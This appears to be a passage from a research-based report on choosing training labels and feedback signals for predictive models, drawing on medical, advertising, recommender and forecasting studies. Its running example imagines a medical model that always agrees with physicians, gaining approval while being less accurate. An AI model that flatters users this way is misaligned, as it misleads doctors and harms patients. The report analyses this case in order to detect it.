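| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.63 | 0.68 |
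| Unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal | 0.49 | 0.31 |

An operator who had outcomes only for catheterised patients would have chosen one of the models in the top row, which ranked untested patients worse than chance. The model for blocked arteries performed only moderately well among catheterised patients but did best among the untested. When Schubert and colleagues sorted the untested patients into ten groups by that model's score, the share who had a major event rose from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest. For the angina model, that share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%.

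The two columns measure different events, so part of the change could come from the choice of event rather than from the patients. A major cardiac event within a month doesn't prove that doctors missed the syndrome. Still, the pattern held for deaths and mostly held for events with blood-test evidence of heart damage. The theory doesn't fit the results neatly, because a heart attack without the classic ECG pattern can also leave the ECG normal, yet the model for those heart attacks held up almost as well as the others.

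In the researchers' simulations, rankings reversed only when doctors tested selectively and the label included illness that the model's input couldn't show. An operator can therefore reduce the risk of a reversal by giving the model the symptoms and blood results that doctors used, or by training it on a narrower outcome that its input can show.

### Prognoses that come true

Treatment decisions based on a prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. Many patients arrive at hospital in a coma after a cardiac arrest. When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families in the US choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record then contains a poor prognosis followed by a death, which looks like a correct prediction even if the patient would have recovered with more time.

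Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients at one US medical centre. Doctors had continued treating 1,026 of them, and their true outcomes were known. The other 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support, and no further data can establish what would have happened to them if treatment had continued.

An international panel of 38 specialists had reviewed patients who died after life support was withdrawn and estimated their chances of recovery with continued treatment, which gave the researchers an unusual alternative to guessing. For 1,428 patients, three specialists had each given a separate estimate. The researchers trained ten models, each with a different way of labelling the withdrawn patients, and tested them on patients with known outcomes. They also counted how many withdrawn patients each model gave at most a 1%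 chance of recovery, a threshold that doctors often use when deciding about life support. The table shows six of the ten models.

| How the researchers handled withdrawn patients | Area under the curve, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given at most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Left them out of training | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumed none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar treated patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
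| Used all three specialists' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the most hopeful estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Used estimates only where all three were at most 1% | 0.924 | 43.9% |

The models were practically identical on the patients with known outcomes. For the others, the choice of label determined whether about half or almost none fell below the threshold. For 323 patients (19.6% of those withdrawn), at least one of the ten models gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so an operator couldn't fix the problem by moving the threshold.

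The practice in the second row is common in medical research, and it could make the problem worse. If a model learns to predict that certain patients never recover, doctors may withdraw support from more patients like them, and the resulting deaths will appear to confirm the model's predictions in the next round of training.

The panel didn't give a clear answer either. The last three rows all use the same specialists' estimates, yet the share below the threshold runs from 0.6% to 43.9%. The researchers also converted each estimate to the top of its range, so "very small chance", meaning between 1% and 5%, counted as 5%, which makes the panel look more hopeful than it was. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better statistics can't solve the problem and suggest that designers predict something else that would still help doctors decide.

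### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

A recorded outcome can be the wrong training label even when every patient has one and no treatment decision makes a forecast come true. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The software's developers wanted to predict patients' health needs, but trained it to predict how much their care would cost the following year.

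The software forecast costs well, and its forecasts favoured neither group. At the median risk score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to lower trust in the health system. Because their care cost less, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If the software had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients above that score would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

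A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of whatever the operator records, so it would not have revealed the problem. To test a different label, the researchers trained one model to predict costs and another, on the same kind of data, to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

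Expert judgement did little to correct the score. Primary care doctors could look at a patient's record and decide about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%.

The better label, a count of recorded conditions, may understate how ill Black patients were. A condition is recorded only after someone diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients. This would be another case of selective labels.

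### Using experts' decisions where experts agree

Weighting cannot help with patients whom doctors never test, since there are no outcomes to weight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed treating doctors' unanimous decisions not to test as labels. If every doctor declines to test a certain kind of patient, they probably all think the patient is healthy, and they may well be right.

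De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, turned the idea into a full method. It doesn't require several experts to judge the same case, so an operator can apply it to ordinary records:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the information in the record.
2. Select the cases in which it predicts a decision with at least 95% confidence.
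3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the cases in which one or a few experts drive the prediction, since those may reflect personal habits.
4. Label the remaining cases with the experts' decision, and all other cases with the recorded outcome.
5. Train the final model on the combined labels.

The third step matters because hospitals don't assign patients to doctors at random. If one doctor sees nearly all the patients of a certain kind, a model can predict that doctor's decisions confidently even if other doctors wouldn't agree with those decisions.

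De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are on average at least as close to the truth as outcomes alone if the experts' decisions in the selected cases are right at least as often as the recorded outcomes. Nobody can tell from the records whether this condition holds.

They tested the method on vital signs from real emergency patients, with 20 simulated experts. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but in the simulation some patients who needed priority, such as older people and those in severe pain, never required admission. The table shows how well each model ranked patients by true need, again measured by the area under the curve.

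| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on some patients, accurate on the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them reject all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them reject all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the top row, experts' decisions alone made a poor training label, but using their consistent decisions still improved the model. The method also worked when only some experts were prejudiced, or when the prejudice didn't decide every case. But when every expert rejected every woman, the method counted their shared prejudice as knowledge and performed much worse than training on outcomes alone.

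An operator can check for this danger by measuring how much the combined labels change the share of each group that the model selects. In the failing case, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the two middle rows and a third, similar test. A large shift is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias, because switching from costs to illness would also have changed the selection a great deal, and justifiably.

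Outside medicine, the researchers applied the method to 46,544 calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. A model trained on this outcome gave too little priority to families whose problems social workers later confirmed and to families they offered help. Training on the combined labels improved how the model prioritised both groups, without making it less accurate at predicting removals. However, the researchers could check these results only on calls that staff had chosen to investigate. In the 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues found almost no overall gain on calls to the same hotline, mainly because staff rarely rejected any type of call consistently enough to provide new labels.

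The method would not have corrected the invented ECG example. Doctors there tested 17% of patients with normal ECGs, which is far from unanimous, so the method would have kept the misleading outcomes. It also does not protect against self-fulfilling prognoses. If doctors always withdraw life support from a certain kind of patient, their decisions and the recorded deaths will agree, whether or not the patients could have recovered.

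### Choosing a label

The right label depends on how the outcome got into the record. In each situation below, the operator also needs enough cases for luck to average out.

| How the outcome arose | Label to trust |
|---|---|
| Everyone has an outcome, it measures what the user wanted to know, and no decision based on the forecast could have caused it | The outcome |
| Doctors tested some patients, for reasons that are in the record | The outcome, weighted by the chance of testing |
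| Doctors tested some patients, for reasons missing from the record | For untested patients, a panel that sees the whole case, with later events as a check |
| Doctors almost never test this kind of patient | The doctors' shared decision, if follow-up of a random sample finds few missed cases |
| The treatment decision itself led to the outcome | Neither on its own |
| The question is about what a scan or record contains now | A panel |

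Random follow-up is possible without random testing. A hospital can't ethically catheterise healthy-looking patients to improve its labels, but it can phone a random sample of them a month later. Even a few hundred calls would show whether doctors are missing many serious problems.

Agreement among experts deserves more trust when they judged the case separately and have learned how similar cases turned out. Even so, experience can mislead a whole specialty. If doctors have only seen a certain kind of coma patient die after life support was withdrawn, they cannot learn from experience that some would have woken. The operator can test experts on cases with reliable recorded outcomes, but their accuracy on those cases may not carry over to cases that never have such an outcome.

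Where neither label is sound, the operator can train several models on different plausible labels, as Schoeffer's team did, and compare their predictions. If they all predict a similar chance of recovery for a patient, the choice of label matters little for that patient. If one predicts less than 1% and another more than 10%, the product should show the doctor that the chance can't be determined from the data.

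## Can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

Even a sound outcome label may arrive too late to help. A patient can take months to recover or relapse, and by then the operator may have replaced the model that gave the advice. Developers of recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or songs to show someone, have long worked with this problem. They see clicks within seconds but have to wait weeks to learn whether the person kept coming back.

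### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

Online advertisers try to predict conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that follow a click. A customer may buy several days after clicking, and until then the log looks the same as if the customer had decided not to buy. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can either train on recent data with many false negatives or wait for complete data that is out of date.

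Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Staff discover 40 of the errors in the first week, 36 in the rest of the month and 24 over the following two months. An operator who checked after one week and counted all the other answers as right would estimate the error rate at 4% instead of 10%.

The usual remedy is to divide the wait into windows and estimate a probability h for each: the chance that the outcome arrives in that window if it hasn't arrived already. With three windows:

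chance of the outcome = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)

In the example, h₁ is 40/1,000 (4%), h₂ is 36/960 (3.75%) and h₃ is 24/924 (2.6%), which together give 10%. The operator can update h₁ with answers from last week, but h₃ only with answers at least three months old. In tests on advertising data, Tejera Vicente and colleagues found that a model built this way matched an advanced existing method for delayed outcomes and beat simpler models trained only on complete outcomes. The later windows still describe an older model, so if a new version makes mistakes that take months to surface, the operator won't see them for months.

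An outcome can also change after it arrives, as when a customer buys something and then asks for a refund. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with this partly by giving more weight to purchases made soon after the click. A hospital should be careful about copying that rule, because the errors staff find fastest may just be the most obvious.

### The condition a stand-in must meet

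An operator who can't wait can try to predict the late outcome from early signals. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that combines several signals into one prediction:

1. Take past records that contain both the early signals and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts one from the other.
2. Give the new system to some people at random and record everyone's early signals.
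3. Predict each person's late outcome from those signals, and compare the average prediction for people with and without the new system.

For example, a school authority may want to know whether smaller classes help pupils graduate. Suppose that in past records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.2. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the predicted gain in the graduation rate is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

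Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California by setting aside one site's long-term results. They needed only six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records to come close to the programme's measured effect over nine years.

The method works only if the new system's whole effect on the outcome passes through the early signals. Among people with the same signals and starting characteristics, knowing who had the new system must not help predict the outcome. Smaller classes could fail this test by improving skills that affect later earnings but don't show up in test scores. Researchers can't detect such a failure from the data used to build the prediction, because no record contains both the treatment and the outcome. The link between signals and outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the past records.

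Approval fails the test in the running example. Suppose the hospital has been using the model that always agrees. In its records, 87% of the answers physicians approved were right, as were 69% of those they rejected. The operator then tries the accurate model and uses approval to predict its accuracy. Because approval falls from 87.75% to 83.25%, predicted accuracy falls from 85% to about 84%, but actual accuracy rises to 100%. The accurate model does better because it corrects mistaken physicians, and that improvement doesn't depend on whether they approve.

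Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way it can arise: an unmeasured trait may influence both the early signal and the late outcome. For instance, people with more free time click more and come back more often, so clicks can predict return visits even if getting people to click more brings nobody back.

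Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once produced a striking failure by accident. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug that gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. The team traced the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

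monthly queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Satisfied search users come back for more sessions but need fewer queries in each, so a rise in total queries can mean that users are more satisfied or less. Bing made sessions per user a key measure instead. The number of questions physicians ask a medical model is ambiguous in the same way, since a physician may ask again because the last answer was useful or because it wasn't.

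### What platforms found

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises what experts from industry and universities knew. It reports strong evidence that ranking content by predicted engagement, such as clicks and watch time, increases retention (more people keep using the service). Ranking that also takes account of content quality often increases retention further, even though engagement may drop at first.

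Two years later, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reported the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change with a good early effect seldom has a bad late one. The exceptions were mostly changes to prices or content quality, and aggressive attempts to make money from users. The table shows three cases from the two reports.

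| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent up after a year |

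Making a medical model more accurate is a change in quality, so the general reassurance may not apply to it.

The best numerical support for early measurement comes from 200 experiments at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with effects measured at 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the early predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days. Overall agreement can be high because most changes do very little. If 10 of 100 changes are worth launching and the early measure misses three of them, it can still agree with the later measure on the other 97.

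Netflix also used early measurements of the same behaviour it wanted to predict. A hospital doing the equivalent would use errors found in the first two weeks to predict errors found within two months. Using thumbs-up ratings to predict errors is different and much riskier.

An early signal may also stop predicting the late outcome once developers try to raise it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a platform where people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every 7 days, it can raise 7-day activity without changing what made people stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and that even a few such experiments help show whether an early signal can be trusted.

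### Signals that change sign

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) searched for better early signals at Pinterest, where people browse and save images. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks, and the team looked for behaviour that came just before this change.

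The results depended on whether the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen. In the table, a plus means that people who showed more of a behaviour were more likely to become regular users, and a minus means they were less likely to.

| Behaviour | Compared with the user's own past | Per image shown, compared with the user's usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | + | − |
| Brief contact with many kinds of content | + | − |
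| Use of several parts of the app | + | − |
| Saves | + | + |
| Exploring images related to one just opened | + | + |
| Deep engagement with many kinds of content | + | + |

An early signal can rise as a count while falling as a rate. If someone who usually clicks on 5 of 50 images one day clicks on 12 of 200, their clicks have more than doubled, but their click rate has fallen from 10% to 6% because they found a smaller share of the images interesting. Professional products that count accepted suggestions have the same problem, because a model can get more acceptances just by making more suggestions.

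The screening was only moderately accurate and couldn't show what caused people to return, so the team tested its signals in live experiments. Rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. A penalty for images that people opened and left within a second improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active. The team shortened the limit to half a second for that group, and the trend turned positive. A quick exit evidently means different things for different users. A specialist who closes an answer after one second may have found it useless or needed only one number from it.

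### Asking people directly

A platform can also ask people what they thought of an item. Cunningham and colleagues point out that surveys have an advantage over likes and clicks because the platform can choose at random whom to ask. But the answers depend heavily on the wording, and people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. To use surveys in ranking, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation.

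*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a recommendation model on survey answers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. The questionnaire asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and let people say they were uncertain. It appeared on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires got a click, so the team had at most one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing the few answers, the team trained a separate part of the model on the answers, then trained the main ranking to move closer to that part's output.

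The team ran a week-long live test in two parts of the service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, but the seven-day retention measure rose by only 0.04%. A week is too short to show whether people kept using the service for longer. The questionnaire appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it missed people who disliked a video enough to leave at once.

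The 2024 review found no clear public evidence that surveys improve retention, although several platforms said privately that some of their surveys predicted it. The review also describes a 15-day test in which Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Asking about worth instead of enjoyment may have brought people's answers closer to the truth, but the test can't confirm this because it didn't compare the question with others.

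### Who chooses to answer

Unlike a random survey, a rating button collects opinions only from people who decide to use it. The main evidence of how much this matters is a survey of 5,400 users of an online radio service, reported in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012). Of these users, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% said they very often rated songs they hated, but only 37% said this about songs they felt neutral about.

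The researchers then had each person rate ten songs picked at random. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for the ones the same people had chosen to rate. The songs they had chosen to rate suited them better, partly because the service played more of what they liked. They hadn't become stricter, since people who rated a song both times mostly gave it a similar score.

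Ratings like these are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of seeing a rating depends on what it would be. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this by giving more weight to ratings that were less likely to appear, as earlier sections did for reviews and medical tests. They tested the method on film ratings for which they knew the full set, revealing only about 5% of them and favouring high scores. The table shows the average error, in stars, of two sets of predictions.

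| | True error | Estimate from observed ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions A | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predictions B | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without the weights, a developer would have chosen the worse predictions. But the researchers knew the probabilities because they had set them, while the operator of a real product has to estimate them.

It is hard to tell from ratings alone how many answers users liked. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down. Users would produce those counts if they liked 80% of the answers and rated 1% of the ones they liked and 8% of the ones they disliked. They would produce the same counts if they liked 50% of the answers and rated 1.6% of the ones they liked and 3.2% of the ones they disliked.

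In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated chatbot ratings to measure the error that selection bias causes. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that started with rough knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond was off by 4 to 13 points, while versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33. The researchers suggest estimating the response rates from the feedback channel, but as the example shows, counts of ratings can't separate response rates from satisfaction. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would be safer.

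Even perfect weighting wouldn't make approval a measure of accuracy. In the running example, suppose physicians rate 2% of the answers they approve of and 10% of those they don't. Thumbs-up would make up 59% of the ratings for the model that always agrees and 50% for the accurate model. Weighting the ratings to correct for this difference in response rates would recover the true approval rates, but the less accurate model would still have the higher one.

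### What return visits measure

Return visits are a better signal than clicks for detecting faults that users eventually notice. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. People searched harder at first, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Physicians might likewise stop using a model whose mistakes keep embarrassing them.

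Retention, or whether users keep using a product, matters to the company selling it because it brings in revenue, but for someone checking whether the answers were right, it only measures approval over a longer period. A physician who never learns that a diagnosis was wrong has no reason to leave the model that agreed with it. The physician may even prefer that model, in which case retention favours the same model as approval does. Many professionals also use whatever software their employer has bought, so they return whether they trust it or not.

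The platforms' success with early signals is limited evidence that such signals would work in professional products, because the platforms' experiments mostly tested whether early behaviour predicts later use. An operator who wants accuracy needs early signals that predict errors.

### Corrections, reversals and reopened cases

Users' corrections are one candidate for an early signal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use feedback users had given in conversation. AI judges often preferred the answers written without it, so an operator relying on such a judge might wrongly conclude that the feedback was useless.

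Corrections can mislead because the person making them may be wrong. When the accurate model in the running example contradicts a mistaken physician, the physician may "correct" its right answer to a wrong one. A correction is more trustworthy if the physician cites something they didn't control, such as a new laboratory result.

Reversals and reopened cases can provide that independence, as Cursor's record of which edits survive does for code. For example, a colleague may change a diagnosis, a patient may return with the same complaint, or a client may reopen a matter a lawyer had closed.

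Suppose new tests or other staff reverse 30% of wrong answers within a month, and 2% of right ones because the patient's condition has changed. In 1,000 answers, the model that always agrees would have 62 reversals (45 of its 150 wrong answers and 17 of its 850 right ones), and the accurate model would have 20, all of them right answers. Counting reversals would therefore rank the accurate model first, which approval ratings did not.

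They can still understate the improvement. If the operator fits a prediction to the agreeing model's records, as in the surrogate method above, it will expect the accurate model to be right about 88% of the time instead of 100%. Most wrong answers are never reversed within the month, so the prediction assumes that many of the accurate model's undisturbed answers are wrong too. If the operator knows the two reversal rates, it can calculate the error rate directly:

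error rate = (share of answers reversed − 2%) / (30% − 2%)

This gives 15% for the agreeing model and 0% for the accurate one, and both figures are correct. To learn the two rates, the operator has to work out the right answer in a sample of cases, including some that nobody reversed.

The calculation also assumes that staff look equally hard for errors in both models' answers. If physicians ask for a second opinion only when the model contradicts them, nobody will recheck the mistakes that physicians and the model share. Reversals are then selective labels, since they can occur only in cases that someone rechecks, and the model that agrees with physicians could have fewer of them than the accurate one.

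## What should experts be asked, and how should they be scored?

Reversals build up slowly, and only in cases that someone rechecks, but an operator can change the rating form immediately. A physician who clicks yes to "Was this helpful?" may mean that the answer was right, that it was well written, or that it matched what they already thought. The table lists four requests that help separate these meanings, with rough guesses of the time each takes for a short answer such as a diagnosis.

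| Request | Bias it reduces | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own answer, before the model's appears | Anchoring on the model's answer | A few seconds, because the expert has to form an opinion anyway |
| Separate marks for correctness and manner | Mistaking good style for accuracy | One more click |
| The probability that the answer is right | Treating a guess like a firm verdict | A few seconds, plus some practice |
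| The evidence behind the verdict | Verdicts that rest on habit, or on facts the model never had | A minute or more |

### Answering before the model does

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the first request with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI tool's results together with each image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the tool's results and could change their answers. The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%.

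Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The flag itself seems to have influenced the radiologists. Those who saw the tool's results from the start reported a finding 20% of the time when the tool's confidence was between 55% and 59%, just too low for a flag, and 48% of the time when it was between 60% and 65%, where the flag appeared. Among those who answered first, the rate rose only from 25% to 40%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, seeing the flags early made little difference.

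Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first took no measurable extra time, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The radiologists who answered first found the tool less useful. Approval ratings will therefore probably fall when an operator adopts this form, even if the model stays the same.

Experts can also anchor on an answer they have already recorded. After seeing the tool's results, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the tool. The tool was right 94% of the time and the radiologists 90% to 91%, so they probably should have changed more. On the findings with the clearest correct answers, seeing the flags early raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the tool was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. Answering first is therefore better for collecting independent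 labels than for treating patients. An operator could ask experts to answer first on a sample of cases and keep that answer even if they later change it.

The operator should also collect the expert's answer in a separate form field hidden from the model, so that the model can't just agree with it. But this deprives the model of useful information when the expert is right. The operator can avoid this by running the model twice on a sample of questions, with and without the expert's answer, and counting how often the model's answer moves towards the expert's.

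### Hiding other people's answers

A second rater can anchor on the first in the same way. In England, two readers examine each woman's screening mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group usually settles the case. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second with centres that showed it.

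When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision, and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, the second reader recalled the woman 2.3% of the time whether or not they could see the decision. Second readers thus seem to have copied the first reader's decision only when it was a recall. Each time they did, they removed a disagreement that a third reader would otherwise have examined.

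Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%), with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. But the centres had chosen their own policy, and the first reader also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. Blinding the second reader can't have caused that, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

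An independent second rating can catch more problems, but it can also add false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a blinded second reader to 99,013 screenings raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or more than six extra false alarms for each extra cancer.

Knowing the outcome can distort a rating even more than knowing a colleague's opinion. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a study of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had not been flagged. Reviewers who knew about the later diagnosis saw signs of cancer in 75% of the earlier images, compared with 41% for reviewers who did not know. An operator who wants to know whether a model missed something visible should therefore ask experts before telling them what happened to the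 patient. The outcome can still serve as a label, but the person judging whether the answer was reasonable at the time should not see it.

### Correctness, confidence and evidence

Experts can mark an answer's content and tone separately, because a single rating doesn't show which one they disliked. If a physician can mark an answer as correct but badly put, the operator can train on the first mark for accuracy and on the second for tone. Experts can still make honest mistakes with separate marks.

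Asking for a probability distinguishes a physician who is 95% sure that an answer is right from one who is 55% sure, whereas a thumbs-up would record both as approval. The operator can send the doubtful cases to a panel and score the probabilities if the outcome becomes known. In Fogliato's study, radiologists rated the likelihood of each finding on a sliding scale, gave a yes-or-no verdict, and could request a second opinion. They did all this in about three minutes per image, partly because the sliders started at 0% and most findings were absent.

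The request for evidence takes experts the longest to answer, but it is the only one of the four that shows whether the model had the facts it needed. If a physician rejects an answer and cites a phone call from the laboratory, the operator knows that the model could not have done better with the information it had. If the physician cites a result that was already in the record, the operator knows that the model missed it. An operator could save experts time by asking for evidence only on rejected answers and a random sample of approved ones.

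### Weighting experts by their record

Careless raters can give poor answers even on a good form. When the correct answers later become known, the operator can score each expert's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reporting, and give more weight to experts with better records.

Suppose three physicians answer yes-or-no questions and make unrelated mistakes. One is right 95% of the time, and the other two are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right only 89% of the time, because the two weaker physicians are sometimes both wrong and outvote the strong one. A standard method weights each physician's vote by the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the first physician and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 for each of the others. The strong physician then outweighs the other two together, and the group is right 95% of the time.

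An expert's score on a small number of questions can be misleading. If 30 physicians are all right 70% of the time and each answers 20 questions, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them gets 19 or more right by luck. The operator should therefore weight experts nearly equally at first and let the weights differ more as evidence accumulates.

The main evidence that track records are informative comes from forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The winning team trained its forecasters, picked out the best and combined forecasts statistically. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than those of the comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with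 access to classified information.

That result reflects the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much weighting contributed. The organisers also chose questions they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes answer. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of such methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. A hospital could probably identify its better judges of common diagnoses this way, but not the people best at spotting a disease the department sees once a year.

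### How scoring can reward the wrong behaviour

A tournament can use the Brier score and still discourage honesty or effort. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) identifies several ways this happened on public forecasting sites.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can expect a better average Brier score if they skip the uncertain ones. Even someone who knows the exact probability q of an event expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest when the event is most uncertain. A forecaster with an average score of 0.09 would therefore expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%. Physicians scored on their average would have the same reason to skip difficult cases, which are the ones an operator most needs them to rate. The operator can remove that reason by assigning the cases and comparing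 physicians only on cases they share.

Prizes for the top few places can also reward distorted forecasts, because a forecaster may have to stand out to win. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting its forecasts on two questions. Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. One leading forecaster on the site Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less after realising that it was "better for me not to share". In a hospital, this reluctance to share would damage the panels that depend on experts explaining their reasons.

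The most striking flaw was in the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and related sites used. It averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. But a question closed as soon as the event happened, so the average covered fewer days if the event came early than if it never came.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after exactly two weeks. Otherwise it never happens, and the question closes after 52 weeks. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on. If the event happens, the average penalty is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks make up only 2/52 of the average, and the remaining weeks add nothing. The expected penalty is:

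0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected penalty is lowest when p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.081 for reporting 10% and 0.026 for reporting 74%. The rule therefore rewards a large exaggeration, although the Brier score for any single day is proper.

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they entered the probability as 1 instead of 0.01.) In the first example, dividing by the planned 52 weeks whether or not the event happens would make the first two weeks count equally in both cases, so the best report would be 10% again.

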